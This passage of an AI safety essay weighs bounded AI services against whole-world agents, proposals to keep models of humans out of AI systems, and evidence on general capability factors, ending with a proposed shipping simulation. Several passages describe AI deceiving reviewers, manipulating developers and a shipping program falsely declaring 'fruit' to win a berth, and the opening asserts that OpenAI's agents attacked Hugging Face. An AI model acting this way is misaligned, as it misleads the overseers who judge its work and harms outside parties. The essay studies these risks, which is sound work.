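Drexler must therefore assume that a system trained on a bounded task will pursue only that task, even if it knows about other ways to raise its score. His opponents must assume that the system judges actions by their effects well beyond the task, and that it can get a better result through some action with such effects. OpenAI's agents seem to have met both conditions when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But a translation system that developers score one sentence at a time gains nothing by bringing down a government.

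Richard Ngo has questioned whether the most capable systems will have such bounded training. Developers may produce them by letting agents learn freely in simulated worlds, much as people learn by interacting with the real one. A company could still use such an agent for one job at a time, but the agent's aims might be wider than the job. Drexler acknowledges that this kind of learning has its own risks, though he thinks the resulting skills can serve bounded tasks. Ngo also doubts that every complex task divides into separate services. Writing about Drexler's ideas, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it often.

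### Leaving people out of the model

Developers can't yet read a system's aims directly, so some researchers have suggested restricting its knowledge of people, an especially dangerous subject. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant call for more research on AI that does not model human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Kumar was then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

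Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. The developers first test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with persuasive supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the AI had no model of people, because it could not have tailored them to please the reviewers. They call such a review a more independent audit.

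Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of an AI's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then 90% likely to be good. Now suppose another AI produces just as many good designs but knows what reviewers tend to overlook, so 80% of its bad designs also pass. An approved design is then only about 53% likely to be good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

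Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving people out doesn't fully solve the problem. If reviewers reject a design, the developers change the AI and try again, which gradually favours versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. For example, if each bad design has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people review a design, while an AI that models its reviewers can take them into account throughout its work.

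They also worry about programming errors. A mistake that reverses an AI's goal would probably do less harm if the goal were to solve abstract puzzles than if it were to satisfy people. An accurate model of people would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing or manipulate its developers.

The proposal makes an AI less useful, a problem Kumar and Garrabrant discuss at length. It is hard to tell an AI what people want without giving it any information about people, and written instructions usually leave out something that matters. The task itself can also reveal a lot about people. A transport system has to suit its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever designed it. Modelling people may also be the best way to do some jobs. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that their arguments are decisive.

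Drexler would take nearly the opposite approach. He suggests training models on news, fiction, law and philosophy to predict what people would approve or disapprove of, and using these models to limit what other systems do. A shipping program without this information might not rule out dumping containers into the sea to lighten a ship. Drexler thinks approval may be fairly simple to define for driverless cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

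### What a system learns from its supervisors

Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, later debated the idea with Garrabrant. Shah first argued that a system's knowledge of people depends mainly on its task, not on who trains it. A system that does physics needs to know little about people, while one that sells things needs to know a lot. Garrabrant replied that human supervision also contains information about people, whatever the task. Shah accepted this, and it became his main objection to the proposal, because keeping people out of the model would require giving up much of that supervision.

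The objection depends on what the supervisors judge. If developers score the shipping program only on arrival times and costs, the program can learn very little about the developers from the scores. But if a manager reads the program's reasoning and marks each step, the program can learn what managers find convincing. Shah suggested that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a number he admitted making up. He guessed that the increase for a marketing system would be about 1%.

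Shah would accept this harm, because he expects supervision of a system's reasoning to prevent more harm than it causes. Garrabrant disagreed, and *Thoughts on Human Models* had not included what he now considered his best reason. He thought it was much easier to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people than whether it is thinking about people to help or to manipulate them. If developers allowed no models of people, they would only have to make the first distinction. This seems the best argument for the proposal, but it depends on tools for inspecting a system's reasoning, and Garrabrant thought that learning to make even the easier distinction might take 20 years.

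Shah thinks a system somewhat smarter than humans would be less risky if people were left out of its training, because it would have trouble deceiving people it didn't understand. But he is more worried about a far more intelligent system trained this way. If it had goals that required more resources, it would have a reason to study the outside world and might learn about people very quickly. The same concern applies to filtering training data.

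Some newer research adds models of the human evaluators to AI supervision. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* addresses the problem that evaluators may misunderstand what an advanced AI is doing and therefore give it misleading feedback. It proposes modelling what they believe so that developers can interpret their feedback more reliably.

### The behaviorist genie and science-only AI

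Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is a milder restriction, because it allows some simple models of minds. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and a behaviorist genie may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. Arbital compares this to B. F. Skinner's behaviorism in psychology, from a time when scientists considered it disreputable to discuss what went on inside people's heads.

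Yudkowsky hopes this one restriction could reduce several risks besides manipulation. A very detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious and able to suffer. The AI might also reason about distant superintelligences or find it easier to improve itself. Even with the restriction, he expects designers to need most of the other safety measures for such an AI.

A restriction on modelling humans would be difficult to enforce. According to Arbital, designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something that humans partly affect. In one version, human monitors would approve each new subject before the AI could model it. If the AI proposed a new subject involving people every second, the monitors would have to check 86,400 a day.

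In the sceptical comment on the page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone would accept the loss of performance. He also finds it hard to imagine a system that people could control until it started thinking about them. He would take such a problem as a sign of a deeper flaw that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

Hubinger has described a similar proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect it to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. It could be extremely valuable, for example by finding cures for major diseases. But Hubinger warns that even if the system thought only about its permitted subjects, it might design another system that thought about other things. STEM AI also couldn't help researchers make other AIs act on human values, since it would know nothing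 about humans. It might increase the danger by making powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

Shah cites AlphaFold as evidence that this approach sometimes works, but he would bet against training a good general scientific reasoner this way, because learning to reason from people seems much easier to him than discovering how to reason from scratch. Yudkowsky and Hubinger both take the risks of advanced AI very seriously, but neither dismisses partial confinement as impossible. They mainly doubt whether developers could maintain the restriction and whether the resulting system would be useful enough.

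### A shipping program without a model of people

Some of the shipping program's work would survive this restriction better than the rest.

| Task | What the program needs to know about people |
|---|---|
| Load containers so that the ship stays balanced | Nothing |
| Choose a course and speed for the weather | The delivery deadline |
| Avoid a port on strike | How long the port is likely to stay closed |
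| Get a berth at a crowded port | How the harbour office ranks requests |
| Negotiate with a customer who may leave | What the customer wants and would believe |

The first two are almost pure engineering, and the last is hard to do well without a fairly good model of the customer. Strikes fall in between, because the program can plan for them without a model of what a strike is.

Suppose the developers give the program only records of when ships arrive and unload, with no mention of strikes. It might detect two kinds of delay. When a single crane stops, there is a 20% chance each day that the delay will continue into the next. When every crane stops at once, the chance is 80%. The expected length of a delay, counting today, is 1/(1 − q) days, where q is the chance that it continues, so the first kind lasts 1.25 days on average and the second lasts 5. If waiting costs $60,000 a day, the average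 cost is $75,000 for the first kind and $300,000 for the second. If a diversion costs $120,000, the program should wait out the first kind and divert for the second.

The program has in effect discovered strikes, but it represents them only as a condition that ports are sometimes in. It has no information about pay or unions and could not threaten or flatter a dockworker. A behaviorist genie's designers might approve such a model, but they would first have to notice that it was partly about people. They would have to notice the same about the program's models of tolls, timetables and queues, because almost every useful number in shipping, unlike in bridge design, depends on what somebody decided.

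The simple model works less well if the program's own diversions cause strikes at the next port. The program can learn that large diversions often lead to long delays, which may be enough for it to spread the ships out. But it would not know whether overtime pay would solve the problem, and its estimate of the delays might become useless if the port hired more staff. To plan well around the dockers' reactions, it would increasingly need the kind of model its developers wanted to exclude.

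The program could also deceive people without modelling their minds. Suppose a port gives early berths to ships carrying fresh food. If the program can try different entries on the booking form, it may find that entering "fruit" shortens the wait, even if it has no information about harbour officials or lying. Removing more knowledge about people would not prevent this, but the developers could do so by limiting what the program can control, for example by having the form take the cargo description directly from customs records.

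## Observations that would tell the two views apart

The selective-modelling view and the stronger versions of the whole-world claim match on many individual cases. Under both, a strike forecast can improve a shipping plan, and a program can load containers without a model of the people who packed them. The two views differ on what happens when planners improve or lose part of their knowledge.

| Question | Graded or strong whole-world claim | Selective-modelling view | Evidence so far |
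|---|---|---|---|
| Do generalists overtake specialists as a domain's frontier advances? | Yes, in every real-world domain | Only where specialists lack data or computing power | Yes in translation, no in chess; few other direct comparisons |
| Does the benefit of off-domain knowledge grow with skill? | It grows | It levels off or fades | Theories disagree; one experiment on a tiny language model loosely supports growth |
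| Does removing knowledge of people harm technical planning? | Yes, and more so for better planners | Very little, if the planner still gets the few facts it needs | No direct test; filtering out one part of biology did no visible harm elsewhere |
| Do systems trained in one domain come to represent facts outside it? | Yes, on many subjects | Only facts that improve their results | No good test; a system that predicted orbits had not learned the law of gravity |
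| Do abilities become more correlated as systems improve? | More correlated | Less correlated, or no change | Strong correlation among language models, with weak signs of a fall |

Researchers have collected far more data on correlation than on the other four questions. But correlation is the weakest evidence about what a domain requires, because several things besides shared knowledge can produce it.

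### Specialists and generalists in five fields

A fair comparison would give the best specialist and the best generalist the same test. This has rarely happened, because systems mostly compete against others of the same kind.

| Field | Leading system | Type | Compared with | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | Specialist | General language models | Palisade Research, 2025 |
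| Fitting molecules to proteins | AlphaFold 3 | Specialist | Other specialists and physics-based programs | Its developers and outside chemists |
| Cyclone forecasts | WeatherNext Cyclones | Specialist | Physics-based models and another AI specialist | Google DeepMind, its developer |
| Translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generalist | General and specially trained language models | WMT's organisers, 2025 |
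| Mathematics | Claude Fable 5 | Generalist | Other AI models | Epoch AI, June 2026 |

The mathematics result comes from FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 led a corrected version of the test when it came out in June. This is impressive for a general-purpose model, but a lead over other language models doesn't show how well a system trained only on mathematics would do with the same computing power.

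Even a fair contest could mislead, because a generalist may win only because it costs less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model costs $1 billion and does 100 jobs, or $10 million per job, while a specialist that does one of those jobs equally well costs $50 million. Companies would choose the general model and stop improving the specialist. Within a few years generalists would lead in every field, even though no job required knowledge of the other 99.

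Tools are another complication, because a language model can win at chess by running Stockfish. It seems more informative to count the general model and its tools as one system, then remove the tools to see how much of the system's performance came from them.

### What one general factor explains

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores and looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the pattern. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, and he proposed a single general factor behind all of them. The simplest version of the method writes each score as

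score = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test

If all the scores are on a common scale, the square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that the factor explains. With a loading of 0.8, for example, the factor explains 64%. The average of these squares over all the tests is the share of the total variation that the factor explains. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation.

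Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, ethics and common sense. Scores on any two tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation. They point out that the tests were all verbal, which may have inflated this figure. They also found a smaller factor that linked the reading and specialist knowledge tests.

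Other studies disagree about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found three, which roughly represent comprehension, predicting text and reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, retained five. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one was enough for ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found one dominant component, using the few models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks.

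| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, although up to three factors are distinguishable from chance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single general factor, which remained after a correction for lucky guesses. A general factor is therefore a fairly robust finding, but its size depends on which models and tests the researchers include.

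The samples also leave out narrow systems, which matter most for this dispute. These studies cover only language models, nearly all of which learned from text on many subjects. Adding Stockfish, AlphaFold and a weather-forecasting system would lower the correlations, because each would score near the top in one field and zero in the others.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index assumes that one number can summarise a model's general ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the model's expected score follows a curve of the form

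1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. With D = 150 and a = 0.1, for example, a model at 130 would score about 12%, one at 150 would score 50% and one at 160 about 73%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own domain.

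The index predicts actual scores well. Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. Across 17 benchmarks (15 according to its methods note), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding drew on largely separate abilities, and nothing else linked them, we would expect a much bigger difference.

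But models can improve at different tasks over the same period without one ability requiring another. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Similarly, a 2025 laptop has both a better screen and a better battery than one from 2005, though a good screen doesn't require a good battery.

### How scale and shared data can produce a general factor

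Suppose that ten skills are completely unrelated, so that learning one never helps with another. Developers with larger budgets buy more computing power and more training data for all ten, and the budget accounts for 70% of the variation in each skill. The correlation between any two skills is then 0.7. For k tests that all have the same correlation r with one another, the first principal component explains

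(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. With k = 10 and r = 0.7, this is 73%, which is close to what the studies found. Yet in this example, removing everything a model has learned about nine of the subjects would leave the tenth unharmed.

Training data can have the same effect. Most language models learn from large collections of web pages, and one developer's collection may have more good text on law, medicine and chemistry than another's. That developer's models would then do better in all three subjects, even if legal work required no knowledge of chemistry.

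Kearns tested part of this explanation on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. He subtracted from each model's scores what its number of parameters would predict, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Model size explains some of the correlation but not most of it. The rest could come from knowledge useful in several tasks, or from the amount and quality of the training data, which Kearns did not control for. He also argues that the main component in a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues, who used benchmark scores to predict performance on new tasks, is largely a proxy for model size.

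Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component captures about half of the variation. The second, which is barely distinguishable from chance, separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. They were relatively good at using computers to carry out long tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering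 and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms the pattern but adds that the mathematics gap may be narrowing. For two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, it was within one point on the index. A narrowing gap could be a late benefit of general ability, or Anthropic may have started training harder on mathematics.

### Whether the correlation is changing

Krakauer looked for a trend by comparing models released close together, which largely removes the effect of release date. One component explained 92% of the variation on five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers choosing different designs and training some models especially for code.

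The selective-modelling view would predict this, but the result comes from only seven models. In a table of that size, even unrelated scores would produce a component that explained up to 58% of the variance in 19 cases out of 20. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks on a test, the differences between them shrink and chance matters more, which can lower the correlation with other tests. Krakauer himself describes conclusions from such small samples as provisional.

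In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose comparing a model with people on each task, then calculating how unevenly it performs. They illustrate this with one mathematics test and one test of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, so its abilities had become more even. Morris and colleagues recognise that two tasks can't establish a trend. A model could also become more even because its developers noticed it was weak at puzzles and trained it on them.

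### The case for specialists that learn fast

If broad ability comes from separate work on each skill, a developer might do better to work on one skill at a time. In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, recommended something close to this. They proposed that the field aim for a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new task instead of how many tasks it can already perform.

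Goldfeder and colleagues extend their point about limited capacity to energy, since a system that divides a finite supply among more and more tasks has almost none left for each. They expect competition to work as it does among animals and firms, where it often favors those that closely fit their surroundings. They also deny that human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks and don't notice the rest.

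They also appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 No Free Lunch theorem, which is roughly that no method of learning or searching does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program must predict whether a port will be busy tomorrow after two busy days. If every sequence of busy and quiet days is equally likely, tomorrow will be busy half the time, so predicting "the same again" does no better than predicting "a change".

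At real ports, however, busy days tend to follow busy days, so the first rule works better, and it probably also works for rainfall, hospital admissions and electricity demand. The theorem therefore gives little support to specialists unless real tasks are about as varied as all imaginable ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure, but the theorem doesn't show how much structure shipping shares with politics. Besides, "predict the same again" is useful for both ports and rainfall but contains no facts about either, so shared structure supports general methods of learning more than it supports a general model of the world.

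Their proposal would not provide the safety that some people hope to get from narrow AI, because a system that could learn any useful task in an afternoon would stay narrow only until somebody, or the system itself, gave it another task to learn.

### An experiment with a simulated shipping company

Researchers could isolate the effect of outside knowledge by building planners that differ only in what they know. They could then test these planners in a business while controlling how much it depends on the outside world.

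The business could be a simulated shipping company that serves an invented country with its own parties, unions and ministries. The researchers would set how strongly politics affects shipping, measured as the share of the variation in strikes, tolls and delays that a perfect model of the country's politics could predict. At zero, strikes would happen at random. The total number and length of strikes would stay the same at every setting, so that a stronger link would make the business more predictable without making it harder.

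The researchers would then train three groups of planners from scratch, with the same size, computing power and shipping records.

- Informed planners also study a long archive about the country's people and institutions.
- Uninformed planners study an equally long archive about its rocks and wildlife, which don't affect any ship.
- Planners with a feed get the same training as the uninformed ones, but also receive four numbers a day, such as the chance of a strike at the next port.

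All three groups would read the same daily news during the test. Each would include planners at several levels of skill, which the researchers could vary by changing how much shipping practice the planners get and how long they can search through plans. The researchers would measure skill with the link set to zero, where political knowledge can't help, as a percentage of the best profit anyone could expect to make.

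Suppose that with a moderate link, informed planners at 60% skill beat uninformed ones by 2 percentage points. If the graded version is right, the gap might grow to 5 points at 80% skill and 9 points at 95%. If the strong version is right, uninformed planners would also reach a ceiling well below the best score, and no amount of shipping practice would get them past it. If the selective-modelling view is right, the gap would level off or shrink, and the feed of four numbers would close most of it. A widening gap that the feed couldn't close would count heavily against the selective-modelling view. If uninformed planners with the feed kept up with informed ones at the highest skill, even with a strong link, that would count against both the graded and strong versions.

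The researchers would have to decide in advance how to measure the gap, because otherwise supporters of each view could claim the same result as evidence for their side. If political knowledge raises one planner's score from 50 to 54 out of 100 and a better planner's from 90 to 93, the benefit falls from 4 points to 3 but rises from 8% of the points the planner was missing to 30%.

The researchers would also need many runs. If profits vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliably detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 1,600 simulated years for each group. Exposing both groups to the same storms and strikes could reduce this to about 160 pairs of runs, if the paired results had a correlation of 0.9. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since one planner might turn out better than another by luck.

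Studying politics might confound the result by improving a planner's general reasoning, as training on code seems to, even if the political facts themselves were useless. A gap between the informed and uninformed planners with the link at zero would reveal this. Starting from an existing language model would take less compute than training from scratch, but then even the "uninformed" planners would have been trained on political facts. The test should also include both small companies and ones large enough to cause strikes themselves.

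The same planners could help answer two other questions in the first table. Scoring container loading separately would show whether planners without knowledge of people do worse at a purely technical job. The researchers could also train a small program to estimate the unions' funds from an uninformed planner's internal numbers. If it did much better than a program that used only the shipping records and the news, the planner would have learned something about unions from their effects on ships.

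The greatest difficulty is choosing how strong to make the link in the simulation, because that choice can by itself determine whether political knowledge turns out to be valuable or worthless. The researchers would need to estimate the link's strength from the records of real shipping companies, for example by checking how much the political news of the time would have improved forecasts of the companies' costs.

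Real companies also face events that no feed covers, such as a ship blocking the canal or an insurer withdrawing cover. A separate team could add events like these after the planners had finished training, without telling the feed's designers. If the informed planners coped much better with them, that would be the best evidence so far for the whole-world claim.
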